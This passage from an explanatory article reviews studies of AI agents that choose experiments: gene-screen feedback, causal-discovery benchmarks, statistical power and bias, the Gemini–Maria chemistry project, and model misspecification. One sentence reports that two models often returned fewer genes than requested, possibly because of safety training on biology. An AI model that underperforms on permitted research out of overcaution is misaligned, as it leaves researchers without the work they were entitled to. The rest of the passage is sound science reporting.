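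The gain came largely from following up families of genes. After one hit in a protein complex, the agent tested the complex's other members, which often have the same effect when removed. Ordinary code helped by counting the opening letters of the successful genes' names and putting the most frequent ones in the prompt. The most elaborate agent also received the ten measurements that each knockout had changed most, and it kept a list of hypotheses with a confidence level for each. It found 2.1 more hits, but it had both additions at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

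Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from true results (the abstract gives 0.8), and the gain was not statistically significant. One reason may be that it often proposed genes that weren't available. With feedback, 45% of the genes it proposed were real but missing from the library, against 9% for Sonnet 4.6, and the program filled the empty places at random. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have learned something from the results but been unable to act on it. Wainrib and colleagues caution that Sonnet 4.6 differs in many other ways.

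The two studies are compatible if older models made little use of feedback and newer ones make more. The different results could also come from the data, because the studies used different datasets and the knockout data have the strong family structure that makes this kind of follow-up effective.

### How much feedback adds

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026), a study at the biotechnology company Genentech, tested more models on more varied data. The researchers used 20 archived genetic screens, again with ten rounds of 100 genes, and hid the results from the agent instead of shuffling them. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, with a penalty for invented genes and unused places.

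| Model (all 2026) | Score without results | Score with results | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 14% |

Every model did better when given results, but the gains were far smaller than the 44% in the knockout study. Most of each model's score came from background knowledge. The models' ranking is less informative, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2.6 often returned fewer than 100 genes, possibly due to safety training on biology.

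The comparison with classical methods has changed since Gupta and colleagues' study. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.81, about twice the scores of two statistical methods that started afresh on each screen (2.41 and 2.59). But AssayFormer, a small neural network that Edwards and colleagues trained on 1,349 earlier screens, scored 4.83. The best result, 5.67, came from letting a language model choose for three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven. The language models started strongly and then levelled off, while AssayFormer started poorly and kept improving as results accumulated. The test may somewhat overstate how well the language models do, since Edwards and colleagues included only screens on which a language model's predictions had shown some success.

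Outside biology, an agent can respond to results without choosing much better experiments. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a language model choose settings for training neural networks that solve physics equations. When they swapped the scores of earlier trials, the model's next proposal changed in every case they tested. But its first proposal already ranked near the top of a pool of random ones. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), a GPT model designed 100 measurements and then proposed hypotheses. On two machine-learning benchmarks, it did better with the true measurement values than with shuffled or missing ones, but on one of them a request that used less computation worked as well as the whole procedure.

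An agent may also benefit from the act of experimenting, whatever the results are. *CrashGym* (2026) scores decisions in simulated market crashes by regret, the loss compared with the best available decision. Experiments cut the average regret of the model Luna from 8.9 to 3.8. A placebo version, whose tools returned only generic information about crashes, appeared to give nearly half of that benefit. The difference between real and placebo experiments was too uncertain to rule out zero.

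In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 was not clearly better than simple fixed rules at choosing which protein variants to measure. A statistical model then used those measurements to rank the remaining variants. On a random split of the data, Claude's choices led to a ranking score of 0.591, while three fixed rules scored between 0.566 and 0.597.

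### Scoring the choice itself with BoxingGym

A count of hits can't show whether an agent chooses informative experiments. Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten simulated environments to test this ability:

- finding hidden sources of a signal
- predicting a person's choices between money now and more money later
- tracking the spread of an infection
- working out students' ability and the difficulty of test questions
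- modelling the growth of dugongs
- modelling a population of peregrines
- predicting survival after a mastectomy
- modelling predators and their prey
- predicting how people judge a gambler's emotions
- predicting people's choices in moral dilemmas about a driverless car

Gandhi and colleagues wrote the simulators, so they could estimate any experiment's expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce uncertainty on average. They compared the expected information gain of each experiment the agent chose with that of the best of 100 random experiments, and called the shortfall "regret". Regret measures how good the choice was, regardless of what result the agent happened to get or how well it analyzed that result.

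The score measures how much an experiment would reveal about the unknown constants in the true equations, but the agent doesn't have those equations. An experiment that is good at ruling out a wrong equation could therefore score badly.

The original results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models. Qwen-2.5-32B predicted well in some environments despite choosing less informative experiments. Models often did better when the prompt left out what the environment represented. In one case, a model assumed that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of the map and kept that assumption despite contrary results. In the environment about choosing between money now and money later, GPT-4o's error grew as it ran more experiments.

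Murphy returned to the benchmark in 2026 and tested Claude Opus 4.7 on seven of its ten environments. He left out the emotion and moral-dilemma tasks because a language model simulates the human participants, so the agent would be uncovering another model's preferences.

### Agents that skip the controlled experiment

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tests a basic skill of experimental design, changing one thing while holding the others fixed. The agent sees variables with meaningless names and must find which ones directly affect an outcome. It can observe the system or, at a higher price, set some variables and compare two groups.

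Suppose raising A by one unit raises B by 2, and raising B by one unit raises the outcome by 3. Raising A by one unit then raises the outcome by 6, although A has no direct effect on it. An agent that changes A and lets B vary will wrongly list A as a direct cause, however many samples it takes. If the agent holds B fixed, changing A no longer changes the outcome.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually interpret controlled experiments when given the results, but it didn't plan such experiments itself. It found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 networks when the experiments it was given held the other variables fixed, compared with 9 of 15 when those variables could vary. In another 15 runs, Liu and colleagues gave it the full network and asked only for the sizes of the effects, and it never ran a controlled experiment.

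More money raised the agents' success rate, mostly by letting them try more candidates, but did not improve their method much. With a budget 125 times as large, the success rate rose from 17% to 78%, but the agents ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of runs at the largest budget and in none at smaller ones.

Across 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, Liu and colleagues attributed 94.5% of errors to the design of the experiments and the rest to inference. That figure partly reflects the scoring rule, which attributes each error to the earliest step that failed. If an agent never tests a variable, the error counts only as a design error, even if the agent would also have misread the evidence. The 15-network comparison avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion, though it is small and covers one model.

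Some of this weakness is easy to reduce. When the prompt included a five-step procedure, three models ran controlled experiments, which they had never done without it. Stronger models still scored higher. Basic statistical tools also helped several families of models.

A classical algorithm did better than language models on a similar task from September 2026. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) scored how well agents recovered the arrows in a causal network, with penalties for both missed and invented arrows. The algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, no better than the 23.6% for a random network. The language models tended to claim too many arrows. Deb and colleagues describe the results as a calibration of the benchmark, partly because random guessing scores so well on it.

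### Testability and power in research agents

Before running an experiment, an agent should also check that the experiment could contradict the hypothesis and is large enough to detect the effect. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that carry out research, mostly in computing, and found that the systems judge testability mainly by surface form, such as whether a hypothesis reads like a testable statement. The steps the systems most often omit include power analysis (calculating how large an experiment must be to detect an effect) and pre-registration (recording the planned analysis before seeing the data). Without a power analysis, an agent may run an experiment too small to detect a real effect, conclude that there is no effect, and move on to another hypothesis.

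Ding and colleagues coded 24 working systems on seven features, including autonomy, released materials and human involvement. None of the features covers testability or power, so the survey doesn't give a percentage for either omission. The rates it does give are for disclosure: 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

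Access to more literature may not lead an agent to add the missing checks. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), adding a search tool lowered the total score of GPT-5.2's written designs from 18.22 to 16.77.

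## Why can more statistical power make a wrong answer look more certain?

More trials make an experiment less likely to miss a real effect, but they don't remove systematic error. They still make a biased result look better supported, because a p-value or margin of error normally reflects only random error.

### Bias and variance

Suppose the true effect is θ and an experiment gives the estimate θ + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the bias and *e* is the random error, which averages zero. The squared error of the estimate is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Over many repetitions, the middle term averages zero and the last term averages the variance, so

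mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance of the difference between the means of two groups of *n* is 2σ²/*n*, or 200/*n* with the chemist's standard deviation of 10 points. The light-absorbing additive's 5-point bias adds 25 to the mean squared error, whatever *n* is. Her typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 6.5 points with 12 vials in each group, 5.7 with 25 and 5.2 with 100, and adding more vials can't bring it below 5.

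A much smaller bias can also produce a false discovery if the experiment is large enough. Suppose the additive does nothing, but an error raises one group's readings by 0.1 standard deviations (one percentage point of yield in the chemist's case). The table shows how often a test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis. It also shows a typical 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of experiments if there were no bias.

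| Trials per group | Standard error of the difference | False positives | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.141 | 11% | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 61% | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | Almost 100% | 0.07 to 0.13 |

The true value is zero, but as the experiment grows, the interval narrows around 0.1. With 10,000 trials per group, a typical p-value is about one in a trillion.

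These false-positive rates equal the test's power to detect a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations, because the bias and a real effect of that size produce the same readings. The sample-size formula gave 1,568 trials per group for 80% power at that effect size. A researcher who runs that many trials to look for small effects therefore has an 80% chance of reporting this bias as a discovery.

Bias can also hide an effect. If the additive raises the yield by 0.1 standard deviations and the error lowers the readings by the same amount, the test rejects the null hypothesis only 5% of the time at any sample size. A very large experiment would give a narrow interval around zero, which would look like good evidence that the additive is useless.

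### Errors that a batch shares

Some errors affect one batch of measurements but not the next. A plate may sit on a warm part of the heater, or a day's stock solution may be too weak. Such errors average out over many batches but not over many measurements within one batch.

Let ρ be the correlation between two measurements from the same batch, which is also the share of the total variance that comes from differences between batches. The variance of the average of *n* measurements from one batch is (σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With independent measurements it would be σ²/*n*, so the batch is worth

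*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 384 trials with a correlation of 0.1, this effective sample size is 384/39.3, or about 10. Adding trials to the same batch barely helps, since the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 10. Dividing the 384 trials among four batches raises it to about 37, and dividing them among 16 raises it to about 116.

The formula applies to the average of a single condition. When the chemist compares two conditions within a batch, the shared error shifts both averages equally and drops out of the difference, so experimenters assign treatments at random across plates and days. Suppose the chemist has 192 vials with a useless additive and 192 without, on two plates, and the correlation within a plate is 0.1. If she puts one group on each plate and analyses the vials as independent, she will get a false positive about 68% of the time. Putting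 half of each group on each plate, in random positions, reduces the rate to about 5%.

Random assignment doesn't help with an error that comes from the treatment itself. The light-absorbing additive adds 5 points wherever its vials sit.

### Meng's result on large samples

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data*, gave a general account of how a large sample can mislead. He considered an average taken over part of a population. Let *f* be the fraction of the population in the data, σ the standard deviation of the quantity of interest, and *r* the correlation, across the population, between a member's value and whether that member is in the data. The difference between the sample's average and the population's is exactly

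error = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

This follows from the definition of correlation, because the error equals the covariance between value and inclusion divided by *f*, and inclusion has a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)).

In a random sample, *r* is tiny and shrinks as the population grows, but it can stay the same if people select themselves into the data. The sample is then worth only about *f*/((1 − *f*)*r*²) random observations. Meng's example was polling before the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely than other voters to say how they would vote. He estimated *r* at about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are worth a random sample of about 400. The estimate of Trump's share would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, while the usual standard error would be 0.03 points.

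A laboratory can select data in the same way. If a detector gives no reading for vials with very little product, and the software drops the empty entries, low yields will be missing more often than high ones. A larger screen will produce the same overestimate with a smaller margin of error.

### The Gemini 4 and Maria project

Nearly every reaction in the first round of Google and Molecule.one's project with Gemini 4 shared one fault. According to *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, the team connected the model Gemini 4 Argon to Maria on 2 October 2026 and asked for research ideas. The chemists suggested looking at promising new reagents and asked for a "one-pot" procedure, in which every step takes place in the same vessel.

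Within three days, the software had an idea and a detailed plan. According to Molecule.one, the chemistry joins primary amines to aldehydes, forming a molecule with a nitrogen atom between its halves. Another step then removes the nitrogen, and the carbon atoms on either side bond directly. Many drugs contain the resulting structure.

On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 reactions, each with two starting compounds, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots ran the reactions two days later, and Maria analyzed the results six days after that. Some vials held promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen was still in place. Chemists tested the products and traced the failure to the two incompatible ingredients.

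One reaction did work. UA.News reports that it lacked the problem ingredient, while the Chinese outlet IT之家 reports that it contained neither of the two. The chemists ran some experiments themselves, then asked Gemini and Maria to plan another round with a replacement ingredient and other changes. In that round, 37 of 96 reactions succeeded, as did six of seven one-pot reactions in a final run. By 1 November, the team had shown that the method worked with a wide range of starting compounds. Inc. Russia reports 52 products in total, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

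If the method worked, the 384 reactions would be a broad test of which starting compounds it could handle. But they were close to a single observation of whether the method worked at all. Almost all of them contained the same clash, so the correlation between their failures was close to 1, which made their effective sample size close to 1 as well. Varying the starting compounds did not protect against a fault in the ingredients the reactions shared.

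The later successes are good evidence that the chemistry works, but weaker evidence about why the first round failed. The second round changed several conditions at once, so the rise from 1 in 384 to 37 in 96 does not measure the effect of replacing one ingredient. Evidence for that effect has to come from the chemists' separate tests. Six successes out of seven are also compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to nearly 100%.

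The team also found that, in its planning, the AI had misinterpreted some of the scientific papers it cited. Misreading a paper can introduce the same mistake into every reaction in a plan, as a bad ingredient can.

### If the error had looked like success

The clash was easy to notice because the expected product was missing. Suppose instead that the two ingredients had formed a by-product that looked like the target in the analysis, and that 300 of the 384 reactions appeared to succeed. The estimated success rate would have been 78%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 82%. That interval would not have accounted for the misidentified product, and a larger batch would have made it narrower.

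The chemists would have had less reason to examine the products by hand. The one reaction that worked would have been lost among the false successes. The next round would probably have kept the faulty ingredient and varied something else, with the software learning which conditions produced the most by-product. The mistake might have gone unnoticed until someone tried to purify the product, several rounds later.

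A negative control, in which the effect should be absent, can reveal a false success early. Here, the control could be a vial containing everything except the reagent that removes the nitrogen. If the analysis still shows a signal for the target, something else must be producing that signal.

A positive control is a trial that should work. The most useful one for Maria's first round would have started from the intermediate, with the nitrogen still in place, and added the nitrogen-removing reagent. The chemists could have run this step by itself in one vial and with all the other ingredients in a second. If only the first vial gave the product, something in the full mixture was interfering. Running only the first vial would have shown that the reagent and the detector worked, but it would have missed this interference.

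A few controls can detect only a large error. To detect a bias *b* with 80% power, the chemist needs about (2.8σ/*b*)² controls, where σ is now the standard deviation of the control readings. If the controls vary as much as her reactions, she needs about 32 to detect a bias of 5 points and 784 to detect a bias of 1 point. Blank vials usually vary much less than reactions. If their standard deviation is 2 points, she needs two blanks to detect the 5-point bias and about 32 to detect the 1-point bias.

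### What a pilot would have cost

Suppose the team had first run a pilot, a small batch to test the plan before the full one, using 8 of the 384 reactions picked at random. Since only one of the 384 worked, there was a 98% chance that all eight would fail. If the plan had been sound, with the success rate of 37 in 96 that the team later reached, all eight would have failed only about 2% of the time. Eight failures would therefore have been a strong reason to stop and look for a fault, after running only 2% of the batch.

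The team did not know that success rate in advance. If it had expected only one reaction in ten to work, eight failures would have been unremarkable, since bad luck alone would produce them 43% of the time. It would have needed 29 reactions, about 8% of the batch, to bring that probability below 5%.

The reactions used little of this laboratory's capacity. In October 2025, Molecule.one was running 12,000 a week, so 384 reactions are about 3% of a week's output, and eight are about seven minutes' worth. Time mattered more. The first round took eight days from plan to analysed results, and a pilot at the same pace would have used a quarter of a 31-day project. Eight reactions should take less time to analyse than 384, so the real delay might have been much shorter. As it turned out, even an eight-day pilot would not have delayed the project, because it would have revealed the failure on the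 same day as the full batch did. If the plan had been sound, the pilot would only have delayed the project.

The full batch also gave the team a clue to the fault, because its one success lacked the problem ingredient. A pilot of eight random reactions would have had only a 2% chance of including that success. A better pilot would have kept the same pair of starting compounds and replaced one ingredient at a time. A dozen vials could then have shown both that the plan failed and which replacement made it work.

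### A second instrument and an independent repeat

A pilot measured with a faulty detector will reproduce the detector's mistake. Chemistry World's *AI robots work together to perform autonomous synthesis and analysis* describes a laboratory at the University of Liverpool that guards against this by using two instruments. Andrew Cooper's group had earlier used a mobile robot to search for hydrogen-producing mixtures. It ran nearly 700 experiments in eight days, using only gas chromatography to measure the results. In the newer laboratory, mobile robots carry samples to both a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which gives information about a molecule's structure, and a mass spectrometer, which helps identify the molecule by its mass. Cooper says it is quite easy to get false positives and false negatives when relying on one method.

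Suppose each instrument wrongly reports success in 5% of failed reactions. In 384 failures, one instrument would give about 19 false successes. If the two instruments' errors are independent, both would be wrong on the same reaction only about once. If the same contaminant causes the errors in both, there could still be 19 shared false successes. The second instrument is therefore most useful when it works on a different physical principle. Requiring both to agree also misses some real successes. If each instrument detects 90% of successful reactions and their misses are independent, the two together confirm only 81%.

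Independent replication changes more of the experiment at once. This helps because results from one laboratory can share a bias, just as results from one batch can. If one laboratory has a constant bias of 0.1 standard deviations and repeats its experiment ten times, the average of the ten results has the same bias. If ten laboratories each have a bias of about that size, but in unrelated directions, their average will typically be off by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

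Repeats by hand, like those that followed Maria's 10,080 reactions with GPT-5.4, are a partial version of this check. They changed the equipment and the scale. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Piotr Byrski cautioned that measured yields tend to be lower in microlitre volumes than in larger ones, so a low yield from such a screen could lead a chemist to abandon a useful reaction. The same team did the repeats, so an outside laboratory would provide a stronger test.

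### Experiments meant to break the hypothesis

These checks work only if someone thinks to include them. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that agents should look for ways their own claims could fail before trying to make those claims convincing. They draw on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must face tests that could prove it wrong, and on the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote that no isolated experiment can establish a natural phenomenon.

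The argument starts from a difference between programming and empirical science. A coding agent can run each new program against a set of tests and rule out the programs that fail. An agent that reanalyses an existing dataset has no comparable test. It can change the statistical model, the sample or the adjustments, but each change tends to add another explanation that fits the data. Ruling out explanations requires new measurements for which they predict different results.

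Fa and Culjak used a US health survey from 2017–2018 to illustrate the problem. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no such link. Both agents had to make defensible choices, and each found what it was told to find. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported a p-value of 0.855.

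The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. Converted to the first agent's units, the second agent's estimate is an increase of 0.005 points, with a 95% interval from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect the effect, not evidence against it. Because the agents were told to reach these conclusions, the demonstration can't show how often an agent would do the same unprompted.

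The proposed remedy is a rule that no result is complete without the best attempt to refute it. Researchers have always known that they should do this, but a serious attempt took time they could use to write another paper. Fa and Culjak point out that an agent that can produce analyses at almost no cost can produce attempted refutations just as cheaply. This argument is convincing for reanalysis but weaker for physical experiments, which still use materials and machine time.

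They acknowledge that existing systems fall short here. POPPER, an agent that designs a series of tests to falsify a hypothesis, works only with existing databases. They expect the problem to fade once agents can run laboratories and design experiments that separate rival explanations. But Gemini and Maria already had a laboratory and still relied on an untested assumption in nearly all of their first 384 reactions. An agent also has to consider that the assumption might be false.

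Suppose the chemist thinks there is a 90% chance that the additive raises the yield by 5 points and a 10% chance that it raises only the detector's reading by 5 points. Her uncertainty about which is true is 0.47 bits. Both explanations predict the same gap between her two groups, so another thousand vials of the same kind have an expected information gain of zero. A vial with the additive and no product should read 0 under the first explanation and 5 under the second, so a clear reading would remove all 0.47 bits. But if the agent considers only explanations in which the detector works, this control vial will appear worthless. Telling an agent to attack its own hypothesis helps to the extent that it makes the agent consider measurement errors like this one.

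### Kosmos and the random genes

A simple way to test a claim is to check whether random data would support it equally well. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested Kosmos this way. Kosmos is an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. They took three of its hypotheses about radiation biology, one of which concerned two separate genes, and rebuilt the analyses. They then replaced Kosmos's genes with thousands of random genes or random gene sets of the same size.

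| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
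| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat judged the CDO1 claim well supported, the twelve-gene claim plausible but uncertain, and the DNA-repair claim false.

The prostate cancer result shows why the choice of null model matters. The hazard ratio means the estimated rate of recurrence was 2.46 times as high for each additional unit of the gene score. An ordinary test for any association between the score and recurrence gave a p-value of 0.007, but more than a third of random twelve-gene scores had a hazard ratio at least as extreme. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that many genes reflect how fast cells divide, which itself predicts recurrence. If so, many gene sets will pass a test against zero association, and even more sets would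 pass with more patients.

Kosmos did better on the other measure, the concordance index, which is the chance that the score ranks two patients in the right order, with 0.5 for guessing. Only 1.7% of random sets matched its result. The two measures can disagree partly because a hazard ratio per unit depends on how widely the score varies between patients, while the concordance index depends only on how the score orders them.

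"False" is too strong for the DNA-repair claim. Four cell lines can fall into 24 possible orders, and 18 of them give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of about 0.08. The data could not have confirmed the claim at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence against it.

The support for CDO1 is also limited. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 0.39% is 78 genes, and any search for strong correlations would tend to return one of them. The audit used the same data as Kosmos, so testing whether CDO1 predicts anything beyond these 16 cell lines would require new ones. Another weakness is that random sets treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to vary together. And three hypotheses are too few to estimate how often Kosmos is wrong.

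### When checks are worth the trials they use

Unlike a reanalysis, a laboratory control takes the place of another trial, which reduces power. Suppose the chemist can run 384 vials and has 80% power when she divides all of them between two groups. Her power falls to 78% if she sets aside 16 vials as controls, 76% if she sets aside 32, and 63% if she sets aside 128.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how large the bias might be. Suppose she has *N* vials and uses a third of them as controls to measure the bias, which she then subtracts from her result. (A third is the share that gives the smallest variance after the correction.) Her estimate no longer has the bias, and its variance is 9σ²/*N*. If she uses every vial for the comparison, the mean squared error is 4σ²/*N* + *b*². The controls therefore make the estimate more accurate when

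*b* > σ√(5/*N*)

This assumes that the controls and the reactions have the same bias and vary equally. If the controls vary less, she needs fewer of them and they become worthwhile sooner.

For the bias of 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is 500 trials in total. With 100 per group, random error is the greater problem, and the experimenter does better to use every trial for the comparison. With 1,000 per group, the controls are worth including, and with 10,000 there is little reason to leave them out. For the chemist's 5-point bias, the threshold is only 20 vials, so controls would have been worthwhile even in her first experiment, which used 24.

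The experimenter doesn't know the bias beforehand, so she has to judge what size is plausible. A few controls are a sensible start because they reveal a large fault with little extra work, and she can add more if the first ones look odd. She also has to consider how a false result would be used. If chemists will repeat every promising reaction by hand, a false success in the screen wastes one repeat. If an agent uses the result to choose its next hundred reactions and nobody checks it, the agent may waste all hundred on the same mistake.

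## What happens when the model behind the design is wrong?

Controls can catch a faulty instrument, but an experiment can mislead even when every reading is right, because the statistical model used to design it may be misspecified. This means that no values of the model's parameters can match the process that produced the data. The best design under such a model may be unable to reveal that the model is wrong.

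### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the chemist wants to know how temperature affects her yield between 60 °C and 100 °C, and assumes the relationship is linear. Let *x* run from −1 at 60 °C to 1 at 100 °C. If her *n* temperatures average zero on this scale, the estimated slope has a variance of σ²/Σ*x*², so vials farther from the centre add more precision. Putting half the vials at each end gives a variance of σ²/*n*, the lowest possible within this range. An even spread gives 3σ²/*n*, so she would need three times as many vials for the same precision.

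Now suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x*². Both ends give a value of 1, so the estimated slope is zero, apart from random error. The fitted line is flat at 1, although the true value in the middle is 0. More vials at the two ends make the estimate more precise but can never reveal the curve, because the curve and the flat line have the same values there. Putting a third of the vials in the middle reveals the curve and raises the variance of the estimated slope only to 1.5σ²/*n*.

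The table shows this calculation for 24 vials with a standard deviation of 10 points. The curve in the last two columns has a yield of 30% at both ends and 50% at 80 °C. The prediction error is the typical gap between the fitted straight line and the true yield across the whole range.

| Where the vials go | Standard error of the slope | Prediction error if the truth is straight | Prediction error if the truth is the curve | Chance of detecting the curve |
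|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 at each end | 2.0 | 2.4 | 14.8 | None |
| 11 at each end, 2 in the middle | 2.1 | 2.4 | 13.3 | 77% |
| 8 at each end, 8 in the middle | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.3 | Over 99% |
| Evenly spread | 3.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 83% |

Putting two vials in the middle barely reduces precision and gives her a good chance of noticing a curve this large. She can then fit a curve instead of a line. Three temperatures can still miss other curves, though. The function *x*³ − *x* is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so a yield that followed it would look flat across all three.

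Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, worked out how far apart the trials should be when the line is only an approximation. They started from the principle that the assumed model is "always to some extent incorrect". Let *c* be the average of *x*² over the trials, and let the true relationship include a term *bx*². For a symmetric design, the squared error of the fitted line, averaged over the range, is

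(σ²/*n*)(1 + 1/(3*c*)) + *b*²[(*c* − 1/3)² + 4/45]

The square root of *c* measures the typical distance of a trial from the centre. The variance part of the error falls as this distance grows, while the bias part is smallest when *c* is 1/3, the value for an even spread.

| Source of the error | Best typical distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.58 |
| Bias and variance equally | 0.62 |
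| Variance four times as large as bias | 0.72 |
| Variance only | As far as possible |

Even when variance causes four-fifths of the error, the best design is much closer to the one that ignores variance than to the one that ignores bias. Box and Draper suggested that an experimenter who had to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance. They admitted that their "typical" case, in which variance and bias contribute equally to the error, was a rough guess about how people choose the range of an experiment.

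Box and Draper also wanted a design that would reveal a bad fit, which favours a different arrangement of trials. The most sensitive test for a simple curve puts one trial on either side and the rest at the centre. They rejected that arrangement because it would work poorly for a more complicated curve. For several variables, their solutions include the familiar compromise of testing combinations of high and low settings and adding some trials at the centre.

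### Experiments that only look informative

Expected information gain has the same weakness. When it is calculated for the slope of a line, it leaves out any doubt that the relationship is a line. Suppose the chemist's uncertainty about the slope, before any data, has a standard deviation of 10 points. Under the straight-line model, the 24 vials are expected to give 2.3 bits of information about the slope if she puts them all at the two ends, 2.0 bits if she puts a third in the middle, and 1.6 bits if she spreads them evenly. Once she has equal numbers at both ends, another vial in the middle, at 80 °C, is expected to add no information about the slope.

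The agent uses its model to predict what an experiment will show and to interpret the result. A mistake in the model can make the experiment look more informative than it is, both before and after it is run. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) simulated this with models that assumed the wrong noise. The standard calculation reported larger information gains than a more cautious one, but its ranges for the unknown quantities contained the true values much less often than they should have.

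An obvious response is to enlarge the model. The chemist could add a term for curvature, which would make vials at 80 °C more useful. Huan and colleagues describe two versions of this approach, adding extra parameters and allowing for more noise. They call these "at best a partial solution" because both depend on someone being able to write a better model.

### How a loop adds to the error

When the agent chooses experiments one at a time, a wrong model also determines which data will be available to correct it. Suppose a compound breaks down above some threshold temperature, and an agent can test it at every multiple of 10 °C from 10 °C to 150 °C. There are 16 possible positions for the threshold. If the agent assumes that every reading is right, its best plan is to halve the possibilities with each test, which yields 1 bit per test and identifies the position in four tests.

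Suppose the true threshold is between 50 °C and 60 °C, but the first test, at 80 °C, wrongly shows the compound intact. The agent then tests 120 °C, 100 °C and 90 °C, and the compound breaks down each time. The agent concludes that the threshold is between 80 °C and 90 °C. All four readings fit this answer, and the agent calculates that no uncertainty remains. Testing all 15 temperatures would have shown breakdown on both sides of the odd reading at 80 °C. A fifth test at 70 °C would also have exposed the mistake, but the agent calculates that this test would provide no information.

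In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) simulated a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. With clean data, a system that chose measurements to maximise expected information gain was soon measuring close to both objects. When some readings could be corrupted, it explored poorly and found neither.

Checking the fit after each round helps only if the data can reveal a bad fit. With readings only at 60 °C and 100 °C, a flat line would fit well, so Murphy's Model Discovery Agent would not ask its language model for new equations. If its pool already included a curve, however, the agent would measure near the middle of that range, because it chooses points where its equations disagree.

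### Rewarding experiments that could expose the model

*Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes scoring an experiment partly by its chance of revealing a wrong model. Its measure, expected discriminatory information, is the average strength of the evidence against the assumed model if a particular alternative is true. When both models predict normally distributed readings with the same σ, each reading contributes (difference in predictions)²/(2σ²) nats, the natural units of information. For the flat line at 30% and the curve that reaches 50%, a vial at 80 °C scores 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, and a vial at either end of the temperature range scores zero.

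A second measure, expected generalised information gain, covers the case where the experimenter keeps using the wrong model. It is the average change in the log probability that this model gives to the truth when the data come from the alternative model. Unlike ordinary expected information gain, it can be negative, which means the experiment is expected to leave the experimenter worse informed than before.

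Both measures require specifying an alternative to the model. Catanach and Das suggest averaging over several plausible alternatives, or calculating how quickly the score changes as the truth moves away from the model.

The measures were tried on two mechanical systems. The first was a weight on springs, connected to a second weight that the model left out. A sensor could record the first weight's position, its velocity or a mixture of the two. Recording only velocity gave the most expected information about the first weight, but a mixture was better at revealing the second. The other system was a simplified F-16 aircraft, and the choice was what an extra sensor should record. Across the options, sensitivity to errors in the flight model varied about fourfold, while expected information gain varied much less. An engineer could therefore give up a little expected information for a large gain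 in robustness.

These calculations on linear models show that the trade-off exists and can require giving up little, but Catanach and Das did not test whether the chosen sensors led to more accurate estimates.

### Learning less from each reading

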